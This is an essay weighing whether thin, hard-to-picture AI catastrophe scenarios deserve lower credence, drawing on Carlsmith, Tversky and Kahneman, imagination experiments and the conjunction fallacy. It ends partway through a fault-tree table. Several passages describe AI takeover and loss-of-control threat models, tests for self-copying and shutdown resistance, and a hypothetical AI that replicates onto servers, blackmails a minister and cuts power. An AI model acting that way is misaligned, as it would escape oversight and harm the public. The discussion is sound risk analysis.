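# Whether hard-to-imagine AI scenarios should be discounted

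## What is a thin scenario, and why are long-term AI risks hard to picture?

Researchers, governments and AI companies discuss long-term dangers from advanced artificial intelligence that nobody can describe in much detail. Some people take the lack of detail as a reason to worry less, or at least to wait. Others think it reflects the limits of human imagination and has little bearing on what will happen.

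When we are uncertain about everyday matters, we can usually picture the possibilities. Suppose a friend is forty minutes late for dinner. Her train may have stopped between stations, she may have written down the wrong day, she may be looking for the house on the next street with a dead phone, or she may have had an accident. Picturing these possibilities helps us judge roughly how likely each one is (trains stop often) and what would settle the matter. But many people who seriously consider what AI systems would do if they were far more capable than people at science, strategy and persuasion find that nothing in particular comes to mind. "They might take over" may be true, but it doesn't bring to mind any specific events.

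A scenario here is a description of a sequence of events leading to some outcome. A thin scenario is a possibility stated with few or no details of how it would come about or what it would look like. A thick scenario has actors, steps, causes and points where someone could have prevented the outcome. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harms from AI, is the source of the word "thick". Its model of a good scenario is one that a US terrorism-insurance programme gave to insurers, in which a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and scatters 15,000 curies of caesium-137 about ten kilometres downwind. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can still estimate the losses.

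A thin scenario lacks specific details but can still have an argument behind it. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, gives an example on her blog. She argues that advanced AI would bring a vast amount of new cognitive labour, which people could end up sharing very unequally. Most of it, she argues, seems likely to go to new agents whose values do not favour a long and flourishing human future. She gives reasons for this conclusion, but the passage does not specify a company, a year or the first thing to go wrong.

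### Carlsmith's missing pictures

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this problem from his own experience in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). When someone first mentioned the danger to him, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but he still struggled to picture the danger. He could picture charred cities, poisoned ash and starvation for nuclear war, and sores, hazmat suits and body bags for pandemics. For AI he had only "nano-bots", which he was not good at imagining. He once looked at farmland from a bus and wondered whether he was supposed to think of it all as computing clusters. When he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he then worked, how to imagine AI killing everyone, the person answered "whirling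 knives".

Carlsmith also recalled how he had imagined the machines themselves before language models were any good, and decided that his mind had held "just a blank". He thinks this was partly his own doing. He had used Siri and chatbots, and a smarter Siri is not hard to picture, but he felt that the real future could not resemble anything in science fiction, so he pictured nothing. This suggests that some of the thinness around AI comes from excessive wariness of specifics and goes away when somebody fills them in. But some of it remains, since knowing what it is like to talk to a capable machine did not tell Carlsmith how a catastrophe would unfold, and he reports that nano-bots still belong to an abstract part of his mind.

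He quotes Grace as saying, "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world." She says an AI disaster would be entirely concrete if it happened, and that calling the risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935 because it had not happened yet.

This is surely right as far as it goes, since no event is vague while it is happening. But the example is a war that came, and other wars that people could have feared in 1935 were equally abstract and never came. The remark shows that abstractness is a bad reason to dismiss a danger, but it gives no reason to expect one. It also leaves open whether a fact about someone's mind can be a clue to facts outside it. Carlsmith once thought it could. He treated the calm of what he calls his gut, his unreflective sense of what to expect, as an important signal that the arguments might be wrong. He now gives that calm less weight,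 but still some.

### Detail, imagery and felt reality

Three different things can be missing when someone calls a danger abstract, and people often run them together.

One kind of thin scenario lacks detail. Its description leaves out who does what, in what order, and why nobody stops it. Because detail is part of the description, another person can check whether it is there and add more.

Another is imagery. A person reading the description cannot form a concrete mental picture of the event. Imaginability is how easily a person can form such a picture, and vividness is how concrete, sensory and emotionally striking a picture or description is.

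The last is felt reality. A person can accept a claim, and even picture it, but still go on expecting things to continue as they are. Carlsmith calls realization "an art distinct from belief".

Detail, vividness and felt reality often occur separately. Carlsmith's images of nuclear war are vivid, but the scenario is thin because they show only the aftermath, with nothing about who launched first or what the quarrel was. The Atlanta bomb scenario is full of detail, yet "15,000 curies of caesium-137" puts no picture in most readers' heads. Even a certain outcome can fail to feel real. Everyone expects to die, but many people only take it in when a doctor shows them the scans. A danger can also feel more real than it should. Carlsmith's example is a person with a flying phobia, whose sense of danger rises sharply on boarding the plane although nothing about the plane has changed.

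Adding detail doesn't reliably make a scenario feel real either. *An Inconvenient Truth* (2025), a blog post by the software engineer Ben Congdon, compares AI risk with climate change and the effect of Al Gore's 2006 film. He thinks *AI 2027*, a long narrative that assigns dates to AI developments, and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both came close to provoking a comparable public reaction in 2025, but neither did. One blogger's impression is weak evidence, though it fits the distinction between a scenario that is detailed and one that feels real.

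Writers disagree about how picturing a future relates to feeling that it is real. Carlsmith had expected AI to improve quickly, but each new model still made him more worried, which he regards largely as a failure to use information he already had. The pseudonymous blogger theviolethour, in *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, thinks Carlsmith has the order wrong, and that the miscalibration follows from a failure to picture the future in its messy particulars. Theviolethour calls the gut a "lazy narrator" that does not fill in the details, and recommends writing stories that connect the abstract arguments to events.

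One of Carlsmith's examples supports theviolethour's view. A friend had told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulated worlds, and he had agreed without any doubt. Months later he saw an illustration of 25 artificial agents in a small simulated town, and only then felt more inclined to believe that he might be living in a simulation himself. He had learned almost nothing new, so the picture seems to have caused the change. Death is a harder case for the lazy-narrator view. People have seen hospital beds and funerals, so they have plenty of material for picturing death, but many still do not take in the fact that they will die.

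### Why advanced AI is thin in all these ways

The most obvious reason long-term AI risks are hard to picture is that they have no precedent. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with new medicines. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but does know what liver damage is, how to test for it and how it affects the patient. With the most advanced AI, they argue, many of the possible harms have never happened and no one has imagined them in a meaningful form, so we don't have a full list of harms whose frequency we could estimate. They add that people tend to treat the worst event on record as the worst that can occur, which Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

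The agent is unfamiliar too. Someone waiting for a late friend can imagine the reasons because they have been late themselves. Their own experience is a poor guide to a system that is better at strategy than they are, since being better partly means finding moves the other side did not think of. Carpenter and colleagues quote an earlier warning that it is difficult to anticipate every plausible route to extreme harm, especially with highly capable models. They think "difficult" is too weak and replace it with "impossible".

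Distance in time also makes AI risks hard to picture. Carlsmith compares this to young men leaving for war among flags and smiling relatives. They might well have agreed that the trenches would be horrible, but nothing around them helped them imagine it. AI risks are harder to picture than the number of years alone would make them, because the rest of the world will also have changed by then. Today's world with one dangerous machine added to it will probably never exist.

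Trying harder to picture the future does not remove the difficulty, because in a very new setting, Carlsmith writes, "any sufficiently-concrete image is predictably wrong". The story that theviolethour wrote to close the gap is an example. In it, demand for AI agents rises in 2024, AI systems come to dominate the economy by 2030, and after that people dwindle while firms run by AI systems control nearly all resources. Each step is easy enough to follow, but the scenario is thin on how the AI systems hold on to power, which is where a sceptic would most want detail. It suggests robot armies, "or maybe not", or perhaps some way that needs no violence. Theviolethour also sensibly does not call it the most likely future, so even a reader who finds the story gripping should not expect those events.

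The term "loss of control" does little to help people picture the danger. In this field it means a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests, but published definitions vary. In the government-commissioned *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it keeps attention on catastrophic cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveys the definitions and finds no common one; some assume that the loss is irreversible and others do not. One policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events, called the idea "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, the term would cover a chatbot that gets around one of its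 own restrictions. At the other end of the range, people could lose control gradually over years as they come to depend on automated systems and stop taking part in running things, in which case there may never be a specific event to picture.

Existential catastrophe, the outcome that worries people most, means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss is nearly impossible to visualise, because there is nothing to see when a prospect is lost. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, people in AI policy often place the subject closer to science fiction, which is perhaps unsurprising given this difficulty.

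Parts of the scenario have become less thin. Researchers now test for particular abilities that a system would need to escape control, such as copying itself to other machines or resisting shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites such work as a way to make assessment more concrete, and also cites evidence that current systems already use limited abilities of this kind in certain scenarios. The early steps are now more detailed than they were when Carlsmith was looking out of the bus, but it is still much harder to describe how they would lead to a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

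### Three meanings of "discount"

Discounting a thin scenario can mean giving it a lower probability, giving it less weight in a decision without lowering its probability, or delaying action on it. The arguments for these are different, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

The probability here is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number. Credences about AI catastrophe differ enormously. In 2021, Carlsmith published a credence of 5% that a catastrophe would occur by 2070, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards. He quotes the philosopher David Thorstad's figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million, which is 250,000 times smaller than 5%. Thorstad has since said that even this is too high, and he separately doubts that estimating the risk makes good methodological sense at present.

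A made-up case shows how the three meanings differ. Suppose a government has a 2% credence in a disaster that would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution costing 10 units would prevent it entirely. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units, so the precaution is worth buying. Now suppose the government notices that it cannot picture the disaster.

- It might lower its credence to 0.5%. The expected loss falls to 5 and the precaution is no longer worth its price.
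- It might keep the 2% but count losses from thin scenarios at a quarter of their value. The result is again 5, and again it does nothing.
- It might change neither figure and decide to look again in a year.

The government does nothing here whether it lowers its credence or the weight it gives the danger, but a bet that could be settled even after a catastrophe would show which it had done. Someone who believes the risk is 0.5% should be willing to stake 100 units to win 1 that the disaster will not happen. Someone who believes it is 2% but gives the danger less weight should refuse, because at that credence the bet loses money on average. So evidence about how well people's imaginations track the truth bears directly on the credence. A lower weight needs some other defence, for example that nobody should allocate large sums on the basis of poorly grounded numbers.

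Whether to wait depends on when the danger would arrive and whether the precaution would still work later. If a twentieth of the danger falls within the coming year, and the precaution will work just as well afterwards, waiting a year adds an expected loss of 1 but might save 10 if the year's evidence shows there was nothing to fear. If the precaution only works before anyone builds the systems, waiting loses the chance to use it. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" of this sort, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

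Missing detail probably delays precautions more than missing imagery does, because many precautions need a particular step to act on. Carpenter and colleagues define mitigation as requiring a scenario with at least one turning point where somebody could have acted differently and reduced the loss. A thin scenario has no such point. Some precautions don't need one, such as keeping the ability to shut a system down, which is useful against many routes to disaster, including ones nobody has described.

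## Do people judge what they can picture to be more likely?

A government that thinks a disaster is less likely because it cannot picture it is relying on a mental shortcut that psychologists have studied since the early 1970s. Their experiments show fairly consistently that picturing an event makes people think it more likely. They have run far fewer experiments on people who try to picture an event and fail, as people usually do with advanced AI.

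### Availability and simulation

People use the availability heuristic when they estimate how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples or associations come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named it in *Availability*. Someone might guess the divorce rate in a town by recalling divorced acquaintances. This is often sensible, because frequent events are generally easier to recall and imagine than rare ones. The estimate goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples come to mind easily.

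Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place. But words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, and 105 of the 152 people said first place was more common for most of the letters. For each letter, the median guess was that it appeared twice as often in first place as in third. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

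A puzzle about counting paths comes closer to testing the effect of picturing things. People saw a wide grid of crosses (three rows of eight) and a tall one (nine rows of two), and estimated how many paths run from top to bottom through one cross in each row. Of 54 people, 46 thought the wide grid had more. The median guesses were 40 for the wide grid and 18 for the tall one, both far below the true number, which is 512 for each grid (8 × 8 × 8 for the wide one and 2⁹ for the tall one). Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference in guesses to the tall grid's paths being longer and overlapping more, which makes them harder to visualise.

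The same thing seems to happen with real dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on availability, on the site Read the Sequences, recounts a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. An obvious explanation is that people hear more about murders.

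Unlike words, paths or deaths, an event that seems unique has no instances to count. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge the likelihood of such an event by trying to construct a story that leads from the present to it. They base their judgment on how plausible the story is or how easily it came to mind. When they can't think of a reasonable story, they treat the event as "impossible or highly unlikely".

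This passage in the paper bears most directly on thin scenarios, but no experiment supports it. All ten studies concern questions with an objective answer, and the authors call this last part speculation. They cite some field evidence from Robert Kates, who studied people managing flood plains. He reported in 1962 that the managers treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. He blamed much of the difficulty in improving flood control on people's inability to imagine floods unlike any that had happened.

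Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that people consider only the simplest scenarios, in which most things stay as they are, and assume that an opponent has less initiative and imagination than they do. Their example is a mediocre chess player who switches sides and discovers many new possibilities. If so, people tend to underrate the danger from a clever adversary. But the heuristic can also raise estimates. Tversky and Kahneman expected that many readers would have noticed an accidental nuclear war seeming more likely to them after they watched a film about one.

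Kahneman and Tversky later described a related shortcut, the simulation heuristic, in a 1979 lecture and a 1982 book chapter. People using it imagine how a situation might unfold and judge an outcome by how easily they can imagine it happening. In their best-known example, two travellers get stuck in the same traffic jam and reach the airport half an hour late. One traveller's plane left on time, while the other's was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both had expected to miss their flights, but most people think the second traveller would be more upset, because only a small change is needed to imagine him catching his plane. The example is about regret, but the same process could affect forecasts by making an outcome seem more likely when people can imagine reaching it in a few ordinary steps. The heuristic matters most when people can't remember any examples of the outcome.

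### Elections, arrests and cable television

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, ran an early test of whether imagining an event changes people's forecasts of it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. The effect appeared on only one of these two closely related measures, which suggests that it is not very robust.

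Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) studied personal events rather than public ones. They had people imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. According to a later paper by Cialdini and other colleagues, people in each case came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. The 1982 paper also studied homeowners who were about to be offered cable television. Some received information about the service, while others imagined themselves watching and enjoying it. Roughly 47% of those who imagined it subscribed, against about 20% of those who only received information.

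That is a large difference in real purchases, but it is weak evidence about judgments of probability, because imagining an evening of films may simply make a homeowner want cable more. A traffic safety experiment bears more directly on whether imagery affects support for precautions. Thomas, Hannula and Loftus (2007), in *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour*, describe a 1985 study by Gregory, Burroughs and Ainslie in which people imagined being in a car accident. When a supposed consumer group later telephoned them for a survey, they agreed more with a number of traffic safety items than did people who had imagined something irrelevant. Imagining a danger seems to have affected their opinions about policy even though they had no reason to connect the call with the experiment.

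Psychologists disagree about why imagining has this effect. Carroll thought that it made the event easier to bring to mind, as the availability heuristic would predict. He also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, and found that explaining it added nothing to the effect. Koehler, who reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), argues instead that people temporarily assume something is true in order to imagine or explain it. While they assume it, they look for different information, interpret the evidence differently, and give less consideration to viable alternatives. On this view, any task that makes people treat a claim as true will raise their confidence in it, whether or not they picture it.

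If Koehler is right, people can come to believe a vague scenario as well as a detailed one, since assuming that AI systems will take over doesn't require picturing how. The remedy would be to put as much effort into considering other outcomes. Hirt and Markman tried this. Explaining a hypothetical outcome made people think it more likely, as in earlier work, but the effect shrank when they also explained a plausible alternative. This may be one reason everyday uncertainties are easier to handle. When a friend is late, several explanations come to mind, so we are less likely to overrate any one of them.

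### A disease that was hard to imagine

These experiments concern events that people can picture fairly easily. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked what would happen if people found an event very hard to imagine, or tried to imagine it and failed.

Researchers told students that a disease called Hyposcenia-B, which they had invented, was becoming more common on campus. Some students read that it caused low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Most students know what a headache feels like, but very few know what an inflamed liver feels like. Some students in each group only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the disease. All the students then judged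 how likely they were to catch it.

Students who imagined the aches and headaches thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. When the symptoms included the inflamed liver, students who tried to imagine them thought they were less likely to catch the disease than those who had only read about them.

The comparison with students who only read the description is persuasive because both groups read the same description of the liver disease. The lower estimate among those who tried to imagine it must therefore have come from the attempt, rather than from a liver disease sounding rarer than one that causes headaches. Trying to imagine the disease gave them no information about how it spread or how many people had it.

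A less interesting explanation for part of the result is that a student who imagines having a headache may notice that she has one and wonder whether she already has Hyposcenia-B. This could explain the increase, but it is hard to see how it would explain the decrease. Koehler's theory also explains the increase better than the decrease, since students who imagined the liver symptoms had to assume they were ill just as the others did. The decrease fits best with the idea that people notice when an event is hard to imagine and take that as a sign that it is unlikely.

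Research on memory gives this idea some support. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, even though they had come up with more examples, apparently because finding twelve was hard. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies of this kind and found a medium-sized effect on average. They also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it could reduce their estimate by up to a third. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect.

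Later papers often cite the disease experiment only for the half in which imagining raised the estimate. Thomas and colleagues do this, as does *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013). The other half matters more for AI, because there the students struggled to imagine an inflamed liver and gave lower estimates. Someone who tries to picture machines taking over, gets as far as "whirling knives" and feels reassured may be making the same mistake.

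One experiment with one invented disease is limited evidence, though. Szpunar and Schacter point out that it did not require people to simulate a specific episode. The event was also mostly ordinary, since everyone knows how students catch things from each other and only the symptoms were hard to imagine. With AI, the steps that lead to the disaster are usually the hard part to imagine. The experiment doesn't show whether failing to imagine those steps would lower people's estimates more than failing to imagine how something would feel, or whether people would disregard that failure as irrelevant.

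### Imagining the same thing again

People who work on AI risk picture a catastrophe repeatedly, perhaps for years. If repetition keeps raising their estimate of how likely it is, that is a reason to give their worry less weight.

Szpunar and Schacter tested the effect of imagining an event repeatedly, with 30 students. Each student listed people, places and objects from their own life, and the experimenters combined these at random into prompts such as a particular friend, a particular café and a phone. The student then imagined a new and plausible event involving all three within the next five years, which had to be positive, negative or neutral. On the day of the ratings, they imagined some of the events once and others four times. The figures below are mean ratings on scales from 1 to 5, first after one imagining and then after four.

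| Rating | Positive events | Negative events | Neutral events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 2.47 → 2.81 | 2.27 → 2.77 | 2.66 → 2.79 |
| Ease of imagining | 3.04 → 4.02 | 3.04 → 3.98 | 3.04 → 3.77 |
| Detail | 2.72 → 3.49 | 2.75 → 3.52 | 2.70 → 3.18 |
| Emotional arousal | 2.12 → 2.44 | 2.53 → 2.85 | 1.55 → 1.59 |

Repeatedly imagining positive and negative events made them seem more plausible. The small increase for neutral events could easily have been chance. A later brain-imaging study, *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, found a similar overall rise in plausibility, from 2.60 for events people had imagined less often to 2.93 for events they had imagined more often.

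The neutral events do not fit the simple version of the availability explanation well. They became much easier to imagine, by 0.73 points, and more detailed, but hardly any more plausible. Their arousal ratings stayed flat. Across the 30 students, too, increases in plausibility correlated more strongly with increases in arousal (0.59) than with increases in ease (0.42) or detail (0.38). Szpunar and Schacter warn that these correlations do not establish causes, and with so few people, the differences between the correlations may be due to chance. Still, making an event easier to imagine may raise its plausibility less when the event is dull than when it is frightening.

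The results for negative events are the most relevant to fears of catastrophe. After imagining events once, students rated negative ones as less plausible than neutral ones. This matched what they expected of their own lives, since 15 of them estimated that 18% of their experiences over the next five years would be negative and 44% neutral. After they had imagined the events four times, the difference disappeared. Repetition had moved their ratings away from their general expectations, though they had learned nothing new about the events.

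So it is reasonable to suspect that people whose work involves repeatedly imagining disasters overestimate how likely those disasters are. Someone who has spent years on AI takeover has imagined it many more than four times, although the experiment does not show whether the effect keeps growing or levels off. The same argument applies to people who repeatedly imagine AI curing diseases and making everyone rich, because repetition made positive events seem more plausible too.

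People may also fail to notice that their minds have changed. Thomas and colleagues compared students who repeatedly imagined replacing caffeinated soft drinks with students who only read about doing so. In one of their experiments, students who imagined scenarios relevant to themselves first reported 11.1 drinks a week and later 5.4. When asked to recall their first answer, they gave an average of 4.9. Students who only read the material also reported drinking less (from 10.0 to 7.0), but they recalled their first answer almost exactly. Predicting one's own soft drink consumption is very different from forecasting AI, partly because people control how much they drink. But it would be worth asking forecasters to write down their credences before they read a gripping scenario, because they may not remember them accurately afterwards.

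### Vivid messages often fail to persuade

Psychologists who tested vivid messages directly got disappointing results, although the experiments above might suggest that adding vivid detail to a warning will make people take it seriously.

Taylor and Thompson (1982), in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, reviewed experiments that compared concrete language with dull language, messages with and without pictures, and personal case histories with statistics. They found little evidence that vividness in itself changed people's judgments. Case histories tended to influence people more than statistics did, but that may be because people make little use of statistics rather than because stories are powerful. They thought vividness might still matter when messages compete for attention, which laboratory experiments usually prevent by giving everyone a single message to read.

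Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988), in *The Vividness Effect*, then tested why so many people believe in the effect. Their participants thought colourful messages would be more persuasive to other people, but those messages changed their own attitudes no more than plain ones did. This is a reason not to assume that a better story about AI would transform public opinion. Congdon's impression that two widely read AI narratives provoked less public reaction than Al Gore's film is consistent with this finding.

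The two sets of findings can both be right. People in the imagining experiments construct the event themselves and often picture themselves in it, whereas people in the vividness experiments mostly read a message that someone else has made colourful. Colourful wording doesn't make readers simulate the event, doesn't always help them see how it would come about, and may distract them from the argument. The weak results for vividness are therefore a reason not to expect much from dramatic descriptions, but they don't contradict Sherman and colleagues' finding about what happens when people try to imagine something and can't. Detail also affects judgment through the logic of conjunctions and the unpacking of broad categories into specific cases, which raise separate problems.

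### Low probability can make a picture thin

If people who find AI catastrophe hard to picture also think it unlikely, the difficulty of picturing it may have lowered their estimate. But thinking it unlikely could also have made it harder for them to picture.

Construal level theory would lead us to expect this. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed it to describe how people think about things that are psychologically distant, whether in time, in space, socially or because they may never happen. According to the theory, people represent distant things by their general features and near things by their particulars. For example, someone might think of a holiday next year as a rest, but think about the suitcase, taxi and passport when the holiday is tomorrow.

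*Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely* (Wakslak, Trope and colleagues, 2006) applied this to probability. The researchers told people that an event was likely or unlikely, then measured how abstractly they thought about it. People who were told it was unlikely sorted the objects connected with it into broader categories and preferred general descriptions of activities to specific ones. The researchers had not made the event itself harder to imagine, so the low probability must have produced the more abstract thinking.

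The influence also runs in the opposite direction. Wakslak and Trope (2009), in *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*, used unrelated tasks to put people into an abstract or a concrete frame of mind, then asked them how likely various events were. Those in the abstract frame gave lower estimates. Low estimates and a lack of detail can therefore reinforce each other. A person who begins by thinking an AI takeover improbable has little reason to imagine it in detail, and may later count the original opinion twice by treating the lack of detail as a further reason to think it improbable.

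The theory also predicts that people will picture a distant event, such as one in 2060, abstractly even if they are certain it will happen. Long-term AI risks are distant and uncertain, and many people don't think of the risks as personal, so we should expect most people to picture them in little detail, however likely they are.

### Stories about AI catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction crowds out public concern about harms such as bias and misinformation, as some critics say it does. In three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits.

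The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate ones. The participants generally worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

So people can become more worried about an AI catastrophe after reading a few headlines, which give very little detail. This is some evidence against the idea that the public will ignore the danger until they see it depicted vividly, as in a film. But the experiment compared headlines on different topics, not more and less detailed accounts of the same danger, so it doesn't show how much more a detailed story would have raised concern. It is also unclear why concern rose. Readers may have pictured a catastrophe, or they may have inferred from the news coverage that serious people believe in the risk. They may also have become more concerned because they realised how bad a catastrophe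 would be, without thinking it any more likely.

### Judging events without precedent

A better experiment for this question would give everyone the same argument that AI could escape human control. Some people would then read a detailed account of it happening, others would try to imagine one themselves, and the rest would do neither. The experiment would record how hard people found it to imagine the scenario and ask them for a probability rather than a rating from 1 to 5. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility instead of likelihood because people tend to put novel events at the very bottom of a likelihood scale, which hides the differences between their answers. Those differences can matter a great deal for rare disasters. The government that lowered its credence from 2% to 0.5% decided not to buy a precaution, but it might well have answered 1 both times on a five-point scale.

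Even that experiment would not show whose estimate was right. Carroll decided which students imagined which outcome, so the difference between the groups must have come from the imagining and not from knowledge about the election. That does not show which group's forecast was more reasonable. Carter won the 1976 election, so the students who imagined his victory leaned towards the actual winner, but only by luck. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that nobody can observe the true probability of a unique event, but hoped that knowing which heuristic a person had used would show whether the estimate was likely to be too high or too low. This helps only partly with AI, because the same person may have seen films that raised their estimate and then failed to imagine a realistic route to the outcome, which lowered it.

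Sherman and colleagues made the disease hard to imagine by choosing obscure symptoms, so the difficulty had nothing to do with whether students would catch it. Outside the laboratory, how hard an event is to imagine may be related to how likely it is. A structural engineer may be unable to picture a particular bridge collapsing in a light breeze because she knows how the bridge works, and in every scenario she tries, the steel cables would hold. If so, her failure is evidence that such a collapse is unlikely, but we would learn almost nothing about the bridge from the same failure by a passer-by who knows nothing about bridges.

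## Does a more detailed story deserve more belief or less?

Someone who finds "AI systems might take over" too vague to believe may ask for a fuller story. Suppose a researcher replies that in 2031 a company trains a system that copies itself onto rented servers, blackmails a defence minister, cuts off the electricity in three countries and ends up in control of their governments. This story is much easier to picture and to argue with. It is also less likely to happen than a takeover of some kind, because AI systems could take over without doing any of those things.

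The general principle is the conjunction rule, which is that P(A and B) cannot be greater than P(A). If A is a takeover and B is a power cut beforehand, then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the last term is at most 1. Someone who gives a takeover a 5% probability, and thinks a fifth of takeovers would begin with a power cut, should give the combination 1%. The rule holds however closely A and B are connected. A thin scenario is therefore always at least as probable as any thick scenario that fills it in. A person who finds the 2031 story quite believable cannot consistently dismiss the vague claim.

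### Bank tellers, heart attacks and Poland

People often break this rule. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second. The students seem to have judged by resemblance, since Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller. When the description said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, nearly everyone followed the rule.

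When the researchers changed "bank teller" to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. So the students' mistake probably wasn't just a matter of taking "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Doctors made the same mistake about patients. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. When the researchers asked 62 of the doctors how they had read the question, 60 said they had assumed the patient might have other symptoms too.

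A plausible cause can also make a more detailed story seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Another group was given the age of an unrelated Mr G. instead, and only 29% made the error. This matters for scenarios because a good one is mostly a chain of plausible causes.

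Professional forecasters did no better. In July 1982 the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

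Tversky and Kahneman concluded that relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities can be highly misleading. They still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

But the Istanbul result has another explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those asked only about relations may have missed the route through Poland, and might sensibly have raised their estimate if someone had mentioned it. In that case 0.14% was too low, and 0.47% may have been closer to a reasonable figure. The two averages are inconsistent, but they don't show which group was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman themselves say that people may overestimate events that fit a good story, underestimate those that don't, or do both.

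The same uncertainty arises when somebody becomes more worried after reading a detailed account of an AI takeover. The story may have misled them, or they may have learned of a route they hadn't considered. They can at least keep their estimates for this scenario and for takeovers in general consistent by asking how likely any takeover is, and then what share of takeovers would look like this one.

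Asking about numbers of cases may help. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many biases of this kind disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. When they asked what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% of students gave the higher figure to the combination. When they asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead, 25% did. For AI, one could imagine 100 futures and ask how many contain a takeover, then how many contain a takeover that begins with a power cut. Nobody has a sample of futures to count, but it would be hard to miss that the second number can't exceed the first.

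### Missing branches

The conjunction fallacy suggests that people give detailed stories too much credence. People also give too little probability to possibilities that nobody has spelled out for them, and this second error is more likely to affect scenarios with little detail.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people why a car might fail to start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Some people saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for all other problems, and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each. Others saw the tree with three of the named branches removed. The researchers later gave the average answers in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980):

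| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Pruned tree (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

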